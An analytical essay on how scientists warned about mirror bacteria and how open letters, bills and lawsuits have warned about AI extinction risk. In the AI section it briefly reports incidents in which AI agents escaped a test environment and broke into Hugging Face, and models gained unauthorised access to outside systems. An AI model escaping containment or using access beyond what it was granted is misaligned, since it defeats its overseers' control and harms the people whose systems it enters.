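In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Northern Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation. Mirror bacteria became a favourite, as Ornes (2026) describes in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (MIT Technology Review). Building one might show how cells work or how life began, and mirror microbes might produce drugs that cause fewer unwanted immune reactions. The foundation awarded a $3 million grant for work towards mirror cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Chinese and German funders supported mirror biology too. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute who attended the workshop, recalls that no immunologist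 or infectious disease specialist was in the room.

The danger had been public for about 30 years before anyone investigated it thoroughly. After chemists made the first mirror protein in 1992, other chemists at Purdue University pointed out that ordinary life could not attack an escaped mirror organism. *WIRED* raised the subject again in 2010. *Biological risk from the mirror world* recounts that the geneticist George Church initially told the magazine that mirror pathogens could not infect people. He later signed the 2024 warning.

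That changed because a longtermist funder paid a scientist to investigate. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, had been collecting research on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016. A member of its biosecurity team suggested examining mirror life. In 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the MIT Media Lab, to study this and other threats. Esvelt had pioneered a way to spread genetic changes through wild populations and then argued publicly for limits on its use.

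Without this grant, chemists would probably have kept making larger mirror molecules while biologists kept trying to build cells, with neither group knowing much about the other's progress. Somebody else might have noticed the danger later, but people had noticed it in the 1990s and in 2010 without changing anyone's plans, so the grant's main contribution was probably the investigation.

### Private consultation

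Esvelt became alarmed, but he was not an expert in all the relevant fields. In February 2022 he described his concerns to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, at a restaurant outside Washington. Esvelt hoped to hear that he had missed something, but Relman was troubled. Relman consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he knew well, and none of them could reassure him.

Esvelt could have published a warning by himself, but he asked others first. This avoided the situation behind the unilateralist's curse, in which the most alarmed person decides for everyone. He may have had this in mind, but the only reason Ornes gives for his asking is that he lacked expertise.

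Through late 2023 and early 2024 the conversations became a more formal investigation. Relman and the chemist Jack Szostak worked with a group that included Kate Adamala, a biochemist at the University of Minnesota who had shared the 2019 grant. They asked experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, at first saw no problem, since the immune system can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind after examining the earlier steps, in which immune cells must detect and seize an invader before the body starts making antibodies.

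The experts' different training made shared mistakes less likely, but the procedure was still biased because people who remain unconvinced are less likely to spend months on a report or sign it. The 38 signatures may therefore overstate the agreement among everyone consulted. The funder, Open Philanthropy, also took part in some of the persuasion. Its employee James Wagstaff came along when Relman visited Glass in early 2024 to go through the arguments.

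The former proponents are the best answer to that suspicion. Adamala and the biochemist Michael Kay had hoped to help create mirror life, and Glass came to fear that 20 years of his work could contribute to a catastrophe. Their signatures made it hard to dismiss the warning as the view of outsiders who disliked the research or didn't understand it. But the group may not have recruited them for their credibility, since it also needed people who knew how close the technology was.

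During the private consultations, most researchers in the field continued their work for almost three years without knowing about the concern. This delay was tolerable because the authors thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. For a technology only a year or two from completion, the same delay could have made the warning useless.

### Briefings, secrecy and publication

In the second half of 2024, while the group was finishing its report, members began briefing governments. Relman spoke to officials at the White House and the National Security Agency and to members of the defence community. Others met the main US research funders, the United Nations, the British and Singaporean governments and funding bodies from Brazil. A few weeks before publication, Glass briefed a committee of synthetic biologists on condition that they keep it confidential, as Zadeh describes in *The Doomsday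 Organism*.

Glass told Ornes that "we were trying to not blindside anybody." Officials who first read about a frightening technology in a newspaper may react hastily or suspect that a rival is already ahead. A briefing gives them time to ask questions. But briefing defence officials can encourage an arms race, as Hilton's guide warned. Here the scientists were describing something no owner could control, which gave officials much less reason to want it.

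The group reached the Chinese government only indirectly, but its 38 authors included scientists at institutions in Shenzhen, Tianjin and Shanghai, as well as in India, Japan, Brazil and several European countries. This probably made it harder to portray the warning as an American attempt to hold back foreign biotechnology, although nobody in the group has given that as the reason for including them.

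Publishing the warning was the step that could not be undone. The warning was an information hazard because it told anyone who wanted to do harm that mirror bacteria might be extremely destructive. A post announcing the 299-page *Technical report on mirror bacteria* anticipated that readers would ask why it had been released at all. The report accepts that publicity is not always the best way to deal with a threat, but gives two reasons for it in this case.

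There were two reasons to publish the warning. First, without it, well-intentioned scientists would probably have created mirror bacteria eventually, because they wouldn't have known about the danger. Second, safeguards against misuse take years to build and are easiest to build while mirror bacteria are still very hard to create. The authors estimated that creating them within a decade would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* puts that project's bill at almost $3.8 billion over roughly 13 years. A malicious person could not do that alone, so the authors thought publication would give such a person little practical help in the near term.

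This reasoning depends on who is most likely to make the organism. Publicity reduces the risk if it is a group of respectable scientists who would stop once they understood the danger, but increases it if it is somebody looking for a weapon. The balance could shift as the technology becomes cheaper, and the authors do not all sound equally reassured. Zadeh quotes Church telling *Harvard Magazine* that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start from published work.

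Permanent secrecy would also have protected less than it usually does, because the basic idea had been in print since the 1990s. It is unclear whether the group seriously considered it. Ornes describes a long private stage but no debate about making it permanent. The group could also have published its conclusions without the detailed analysis of feasibility. That would have revealed less, but it would have prevented other scientists from looking for errors, which the group had asked them to do.

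The public hardly reacted. The bioethicist Laurie Zoloth, who had heard Glass's advance briefing, expected an outcry and was shocked that there wasn't one. This limited both the attention hazard and the benefit. The authors most needed to reach well-intentioned researchers, but at a panel on mirror life at a large synthetic biology exhibition in Paris in October 2025, most of the audience had heard of mirror life only briefly or not at all.

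### The exemption for mirror molecules

Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe. The recommendation covers even bacteria with built-in safeguards, because safeguards can fail or be removed. They also asked funders not to support such work and governments to consider controls on some of the major components.

They proposed no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for other purposes and said most research on synthetic cells should continue. The body breaks down mirror molecules slowly, which makes them useful as drugs. Etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients, consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids, and more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one. A ban on all mirror chemistry would have deprived patients of some useful drugs and turned drug companies into opponents.

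The exemption left the boundary vague. Evans (2025) and four co-authors agree that nobody should make mirror bacteria, but call the statement "strong but incomplete" because it did not specify which earlier steps researchers may take. In a reply in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* (Issues in Science and Technology), a scientist at RAND, a US research institute, favours a wide margin even if it prevents some useful research. The scientist argues that people who want to cause harm could probably never make mirror organisms unless legitimate laboratories had done the difficult work first.

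Exempt research has also moved quickly. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota announced SpudCell, a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness that isn't fully alive but can grow, copy its genome and divide for a few generations. Scientists at the National University of Singapore write in The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* that such progress may leave less time to act than the 2024 estimate suggested, and that AI could shorten that time further.

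### Whether the danger is inflated

Andy Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that mirror bacteria could thrive. In the Scientific American article *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he said they would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage", struggling to find food and having to compete with natural organisms that are well adapted to their surroundings.

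Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the warning, accepts that mirror bacteria would grow more slowly but expects them to die more slowly too. Suppose, for illustration, that each ordinary bacterium in a patch of soil produces one new cell a day on average, and predators and viruses kill cells at the same rate, so the population stays level. If each mirror bacterium produced only 0.3 new cells a day but the death rate was 0.1 a day, their population would grow at a net rate of 0.2 a day and double about every three and a half days. If scarce food cut their reproduction below 0.1, they would die out. Ellington and Oehm therefore disagree about whether reproduction would outpace death outside the laboratory. The answer may differ between soil, seawater and the inside of an animal.

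The evidence about the immune system also conflicts. Some critics point out that certain sugars exist in both left- and right-handed forms, even on pathogens, and that the immune system can recognise both. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies. More experiments with mirror molecules could narrow this disagreement, and Adamala and colleagues support them as long as they don't involve making mirror bacteria or their key components.

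Other critics think the subject takes attention from more pressing problems. Ellington would put the danger at about "position 382" on a list of threats to humanity and would rather spend the money on known pandemic risks. Alexander Titus, a member of a US commission on biotechnology, fears that biosecurity experts will seem like the boy who cried wolf. The worry about credibility is reasonable, since a false alarm could make officials less willing to listen to the next warning. The worry about diverted resources is weaker because so few people work on the risk. James Smith, who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that supports this work, said in late 2025 that only about ten people did it full time.

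*Mirror Life* (Turner, 2025) summarises Titus's historical argument that scientists have repeatedly called for bans, beginning with recombinant DNA, and that the disasters they feared never came, while the benefits did. The same history suggests that a temporary pause can do little harm, since the recombinant DNA moratorium ended within about a year and the technique still gave diabetics a new source of insulin. Nobody knows how many accidents the later safety rules prevented.

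Zadeh links part of the disagreement to longtermists' concern with even very small chances of extinction. That concern may explain why Open Philanthropy paid for the inquiry, but the case against mirror bacteria doesn't depend on it, because people alive today would be among the victims if the authors are right about the danger.

The warning has gained some support from scientists who usually defend risky experiments. In June 2026 the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall applied three questions they had developed for research on dangerous pathogens. They asked whether the work addresses a serious threat, whether suitable experts have weighed its risks and benefits, and whether those risks can be reduced. They concluded that making mirror organisms fails the test. Wain-Hobson, in *More tedium to call out*, calls the two "fierce supporters" of research that gives pathogens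 new abilities. Their conclusion is not fully independent, because they relied partly on the consensus of discussions that the scientists who issued the warning had helped to organise.

### The dispute over mirror ribosomes

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, is the most prominent scientific critic of early restrictions. In a *Nature* comment, *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Zhu (2025) warns against letting anxiety obscure how much remains unknown. Zhu considers mirror organisms far beyond present-day science and compares a ban now to banning alternating current before electrification.

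Part of this argument doesn't apply to the warning, which had exempted most research on mirror molecules. The actual disagreement is over mirror ribosomes. A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins, and Zhu has spent a decade working towards a mirror version. Zhu thinks it could produce mirror drugs more efficiently than chemical methods and speed up the search for new ones.

Adamala sees the mirror ribosome as a natural place to stop because she thinks the remaining steps to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Glass also expects that a mirror ribosome would shorten the usual estimate of 10 to 30 years. But Ornes reports that Zhu believes a "foundational gap" would remain between such a tool and a living organism. No published experiment can settle this because nobody has made a complete mirror ribosome.

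Both sides have something at stake. A ban would end a project Zhu has worked on for ten years. Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life* quotes the founder of a company developing mirror drugs, who calls most of the concerns overblown, and a scientist at another such company, who warns against restricting research too early. Oehm signed the warning even though he helped found a company that works on mirror proteins (described in BBC Science Focus).

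A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why people can agree about banning mirror bacteria but disagree about banning mirror ribosomes. Suppose a catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm. A ban on creating mirror bacteria would sacrifice 1 unit of benefit and halve the chance of catastrophe. A further ban on mirror ribosomes would sacrifice 20 units, because it gives up useful drugs, and halve the remaining chance.

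| Chance of catastrophe without any ban | Harm avoided by banning mirror bacteria (cost: 1) | Further harm avoided by banning mirror ribosomes (cost: 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 25 |
| 0.5% | 25 | 12.5 |
| 0.01% | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Somebody who puts the chance at 1% should favour both bans, while somebody who puts it at 0.5% should favour only the ban on bacteria, so a small difference in their estimates puts them on opposite sides of the ribosome dispute. Only somebody with an estimate as low as the one in the last row would reject both bans.

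Turner instead proposes adaptive governance, which means building safeguards and watching developments closely while research continues. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) reply in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND report, that this offers little protection because there would be few reliable warning signs. Containment might also become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. This is a strong objection to waiting until a mirror organism exists, but a weaker one to the proposal in The Straits Times to increase scrutiny in stages as research comes closer to a self-replicating organism. That proposal would only work, however, if somebody could tell how close each project was.

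### What the warning has achieved

By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for rules to prevent mirror life. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large philanthropic funders said they would not fund research leading to a mirror microorganism. Sloan also helps pay for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, so its refusal came partly from people already involved in the campaign. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to develop rules.

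The firmest rule so far is a US policy on high-risk life sciences research, published on 20 July 2026 (United States Government, 2026). It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" work, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous, and a footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in this category. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The government was already preparing a policy on gain-of-function research, but it would probably not have mentioned mirror organisms without the 2024 warning.

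The policy has large gaps. It does not prohibit privately funded research, and the government says such a ban would need further legislation. Institutions that take federal money must report privately funded work of this kind, but other institutions are only encouraged to supervise it. The rule is also a footnote to a broader and more contested policy, so a later administration could remove it while changing something else.

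Support for a ban is less complete than these decisions suggest. Smith told Ornes that no one really believes scientists should make mirror life on present evidence. But the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports that participants in an October 2025 workshop were divided on whether to prohibit research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms at this stage: 27% said yes, 31% said no and 42% were unsure. Four in five wanted governments to start considering rules. One workshop can't represent the whole field, and participants who didn't support a ban may still have thought the research unwise.

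In a July 2026 RAND publication, Kalra and colleagues urge the United States to work with other scientific powers, especially China, on shared risk assessments and norms. They call secrecy "infeasible and destabilizing" because the materials and skills exist around the world. They also ask the government to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so, and to be very careful with statements that might encourage competition. The United States would give up little by making this promise, since a weapon that also kills its owner's population and crops has no obvious military use. Kalra and colleagues still worry that some government might wrongly think it could control such a weapon.

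A companion RAND paper, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, proposes that governments lead public communication. It gives five principles:

- use accessible language
- be transparent
- choose analogies carefully
- adapt the message to each audience
- prepare for objections, misunderstandings and errors.

The advice about analogies is meant to guard against framings that are hard to change once they catch on. Scientists and journalists have already described mirror bacteria as "space invaders" and a "second tree of life". The biologist Deepa Agashe prefers to compare them to the cane toad, which spread through Australia because few predators could survive its poison. Her comparison explains the mechanism better, but it could make the danger seem smaller than the authors believe, since the toad did not infect other species.

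Scientists met in Singapore on 28 and 29 September 2026 to develop recommendations, which they plan to publish within months. Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026) reports that Church wants to extend the checks that already apply to companies making DNA, encourage people to report suspicious research and impose severe penalties, including prison. More controversially, he would have psychologists assess researchers in the field. The meeting did not settle where research should stop, and there is still no binding global ban.

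Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, thinks funders and academic publishers have the most power to stop the work, because scientists need both. She also warns that research can continue during a moratorium. After the US National Institutes of Health lifted a three-year pause on certain virus experiments in 2017, researchers quickly published many results, which suggested to her that they had kept working in the background.

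### Why early action was cheap

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls mirror life a rare policy opportunity and compares it with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons already existed and gave countries a strategic advantage when experts warned about them. Nobody has made mirror bacteria, and by most accounts they would have few benefits that scientists could not get in other ways. Laboratories can make useful mirror molecules without them. A permanent ban would mainly mean giving up a remarkable scientific achievement and perhaps a more efficient way to manufacture some drugs.

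This also explains why the campaign met so little organised opposition. Participants in Singapore noted that no economic or strategic interests are yet lobbying for mirror life. The scientists with the most to lose were few, and several helped to write the warning. Careful consultation probably improved its quality and reception, but a group that took the same steps to warn about a profitable technology would face companies and governments with strong reasons to resist. The dispute over ribosomes shows how quickly agreement weakens when a restriction would deprive someone of a useful product.

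Those favourable conditions may not last. Glass can imagine a future drug company promising to build completely safe mirror life and keep it contained, which he considers impossible to guarantee. If that company funded the research without federal money, current American policy would not stop it.

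## Open letters and public warnings about AI

Unlike the scientists who warned against mirror bacteria, people who warn about AI are asking some of the world's richest companies to slow or stop work that already earns them money. Two non-profits published three prominent warnings of this kind between 2023 and 2025, which differed mainly in how much they asked for.

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement |
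|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 March 2023 | 30 May 2023 | 22 October 2025 |
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety | Future of Life Institute |
| Request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
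| Signatories | 31,810, including Elon Musk and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio | Hundreds, including Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | More than 134,000, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry |

### How companies and governments responded

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The institute called for a public and verifiable pause by every leading company, and asked governments to impose one if the companies refused. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented. Semafor later wrote in *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) that Silicon Valley "did not heed" the call. No government imposed a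 moratorium.

A company that stopped alone would have fallen behind, and the signatories had no way to make all the companies stop together. The request was also easy to misread. Nine days later, the institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw existing products. It described the limit as models "larger than GPT-4", though a larger model is not always more powerful.

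The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* avoided these problems by asking for almost nothing. Its single 22-word sentence ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war and mentions no law, company or deadline. The center wanted to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts took them seriously. Heads of AI companies could sign without changing their plans, and they went on building stronger models. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

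*Big bang, low bar* notes that the White House and 10 Downing Street began discussing existential risk from AI before Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The extinction statement probably helped draw this attention, but ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject months earlier, and much of the attention might have come anyway.

The superintelligence statement again made a specific request. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories at the launch. The statement has had no visible effect on what companies build. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that British MPs called for a prohibition that December and that the House of Lords debated an international moratorium a month later. But García Martínez works for ControlAI, a campaign group that had been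 briefing parliamentarians for a year, so it is unclear how much the statement added.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

After the first two warnings, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords later called fears for human survival exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, although it didn't rule out a catastrophe.

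Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this fear in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second that May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

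One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items to sound like the *New York Times*. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

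The headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
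|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the drop of 0.42 fits the distraction theory. It narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The only figure in the table that remained significant, +0.18, is in the opposite direction. Every group in the third experiment thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

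This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about months of repeated coverage, because participants answered after a single exposure. They also rated each problem separately, so they could give every problem a high score, whereas ministers have limited budgets and newspapers have limited space. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), notes that the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention is still an open question.

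Recent lawsuits suggest that the two concerns can support each other. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. The states also asked the courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they share human values.

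### Credibility after a false alarm

If no disaster follows a warning, people can also come to trust later warnings less. How much less they should trust them depends on how likely the people giving the first warning said disaster was. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that those people are right and a 50% chance that there is no danger at all. If they warned of a 10% chance of disaster by a certain date, and the date passes safely, the listener should lower the chance that they were right only from 50% to about 47%. If they had warned of a 90% chance, the listener should lower it to about 9%.

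The pause letter didn't predict a disaster within six months, and the extinction statement gave no probability or date, so later events could not refute either. People may still wrongly remember them as making such predictions, but polls give no clear sign that this happened. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites several polls in which about 60% of people remained concerned about losing control of AI, and others in which concern about AI's harms fell.

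Events in 2026 made the warnings more believable. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) found that people outside AI companies were increasingly treating talk of extinction as a safety warning rather than a thought experiment. If the first serious incidents had come ten years later, the warnings of 2023 might have seemed much less believable.

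### Hype, a race between nations and new competitors

Critics also feared that warnings would advertise AI's power and attract investment. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes the claim that talk of existential risk increases investment in the digital economy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT increased both investment and fear. The timing supports this, since ChatGPT came out four months before the pause letter. Warnings may have added to the excitement, but a product people could try for themselves probably added far more.

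There is better evidence that requests for a pause lead politicians to think about China. When an interviewer asked Vice President J.D. Vance whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance worried that China would continue and gain power over Americans. The idea of a race was already common, so this doesn't show that open letters created it. The letters' organizers tried to counter it. The Future of Life Institute wanted the pause to include "all key actors", and researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the extinction statement.

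The pause letter can't have given Elon Musk, the most obvious candidate, the idea of starting a competing AI company. He signed the letter and launched xAI in the same year, but he had registered the company about two weeks before the letter appeared. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati signed the extinction statement as leaders of OpenAI and later founded their own AI companies, but they already knew more about the technology than a public statement could have taught them. Concern about AI has brought in competitors mainly through private introductions and jobs at existing companies, as in the early history of DeepMind and Anthropic. A public warning could still attract an investor or a government that had ignored AI, though nobody has documented a clear case.

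### Which messages move people

People can believe a warning without acting on it. *Effective AI Outreach* cites a 2023 US survey in which 22% of adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years, but 72% worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life.

Trippenbach and colleagues looked for messages that might close this gap. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans groups of four messages, drawn at random from 18, and asked which was most and which was least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition. Each person answered 15 of these questions. Messages about jobs scored highest, closely followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk came last overall. The researchers propose that existential risk scored low because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and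 respond more to dangers they can relate to their own lives.

The method can only rank messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked message might still persuade many people. The study tested only three messages on each theme, and a single unpopular one, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, pulled down the average for mental health. Most of the researchers worked for organisations that campaign or advise on public policy. The study also measured what people said would move them. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the issue with political action, and they would have to make that connection before a campaign about jobs could change the law.

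Social Change Lab, a British research group, came closer to measuring action in a randomised trial published in March 2026. The group had 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms and scored how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored 100 and human extinction 14. Jobs, which ranked first in the American study, scored 58. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

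Other tests suggest that the order of a message matters. In July and August 2026, a polling company ran focus groups of liberal and conservative men and women, who used dials to record their reactions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence worked with all of them. It began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then turned to the Hugging Face incident, and then to catastrophe. Because focus groups are small, this is a promising idea to test rather than an estimate of the effect on the public.

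A longer discussion can also change minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The participants had chosen to attend, and the survey had no comparison group and no follow-up to see whether the change lasted.

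### The case for blunt warnings

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks people who work on AI policy are too timid. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argues that if a speaker seems embarrassed to mention extinction, listeners will treat the idea as embarrassing. A modest proposal can also undermine the warning behind it, since people who really expected everyone to die would ask companies for much more than an annual report.

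Soares's evidence is mostly how people responded to the book before it was published. The authors approached seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment, and people who agree to read a book with such a title may be unusually open to its argument. A friend of Soares who had helped to draft a failed California bill on AI thought the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares thought it had been too mild, but accepted that they could not tell from its failure who was right.

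ControlAI asks British parliamentarians to sign a short statement that begins by citing the 2023 warnings about extinction. García Martínez and colleagues showed a draft to staff and MPs, all of whom predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". According to a favourable comparison with eight other British campaigns, co-written by lgonza, the statement had 125 signatories after 16 months, with about three staff working on the campaign full time. When the campaign began, only one sitting legislator anywhere in the world had signed a statement about extinction from AI.

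The comparison was written by members of a group that works with ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on the draft. It ranks ControlAI's recruitment speed at or near the top, but 32 of the 125 signatories sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Without them, ControlAI recruited about six parliamentarians a month, slightly fewer than the seven MPs a month who joined a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership. But that campaign had well-connected leaders and a popular cause, while ControlAI started with no contacts.

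These signatures show that the advisers' prediction was wrong, but they don't show that a blunt message works better than a careful one, because ControlAI never tried a milder statement for comparison. The statement it used is also less blunt than it seems, because the word "extinction" appears in a sentence about what scientists and company leaders have said, so an MP can sign without personally making the claim.

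The results also conflict less with the message tests than they might seem to. Trippenbach and colleagues asked members of the public to choose between short messages, while ControlAI's staff meet politicians one at a time and can answer objections. A campaign could reasonably use blunt warnings in private briefings and start with familiar harms in its advertising. García Martínez would add that the two must be consistent, because a politician who finds a different message elsewhere will stop trusting the person who briefed them.

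### A bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned similar demands into a bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be forced to dissolve.

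The bill is much stricter than the 2025 superintelligence statement. The statement's signatories wanted a ban that could end once scientists and the public were satisfied, while the bill's ban is permanent. The bill also defines superintelligence more broadly. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes the statement's target as AI "vastly more capable than humans". The bill covers any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A court might decide that this includes models already in use, which many of the statement's supporters never asked to ban.

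It is hard to say how much the open letters contributed to Senator Sanders's bill to ban superintelligent AI. Sanders said scientists had been clear that AI was an existential threat, and the public statements made that easy to show. But MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that his office justified the bill by pointing to recent incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The incidents would probably have led to new bills even without the letters, though perhaps not to one that banned superintelligence by name.

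The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass in Congress, which Republicans then controlled. Some current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but President Trump has resisted broad federal oversight of AI. Both sponsors are progressives, so the bill could also make a ban look like a left-wing cause. The earlier statement had avoided this by recruiting people such as Bannon. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a similar bill that the campaign group ControlAI drafted. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this type very rarely become law.

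### Warnings as evidence in court

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current model (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). The non-profits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community's health or property.

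Much of the complaint against the AI companies consists of their own warnings. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* mentions Dario Amodei's estimate of a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" and Musk's remark in 2023 that AI could destroy civilisation. The complaint also cites a filing to investors from two days earlier, in which Anthropic acknowledged that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

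In a similar earlier case, a Hawaii resident asked a federal court in 2025 to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company showed it had adopted the safety measures it had called for. The plaintiff's article in TodayHeadline, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, cites Sam Altman's signature on the extinction statement. OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a political question for Congress and the president. The companies may give the same answer in San Francisco. A judge who granted the non-profits' request would also have to decide how to measure capability, and companies outside the lawsuit could continue.

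Lawsuits like this could make company leaders less candid, since a frank estimate of the danger can become evidence against them. That would deprive the public of warnings from the people who know the newest systems best. A company that sells shares must tell investors about serious risks, but the law doesn't require an executive to give a probability in an interview or sign an open letter.

Legal pressure may also succeed where the pause letter failed. In September, Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. An OpenAI spokesperson then said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The Hugging Face incident may have prompted the pause instead, so the timing doesn't prove that Florida's request caused it.

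### What each patch gives up

Testing messages takes money and time. Social Change Lab asked for $52,750 on Manifund, a project-funding website, to pay for six months of experiments, interviews and historical research. It warned that the results might not carry over to real campaigns and that the debate might move faster than the research. A campaign that follows its test results may also ask for the wrong thing. People alarmed about jobs may demand retraining, and people alarmed about children may demand age limits for chatbots, but neither policy would stop a company from building a model it can't control. Trippenbach and colleagues expect concern about everyday harms to create demand for broader safeguards, but their survey did not test this.

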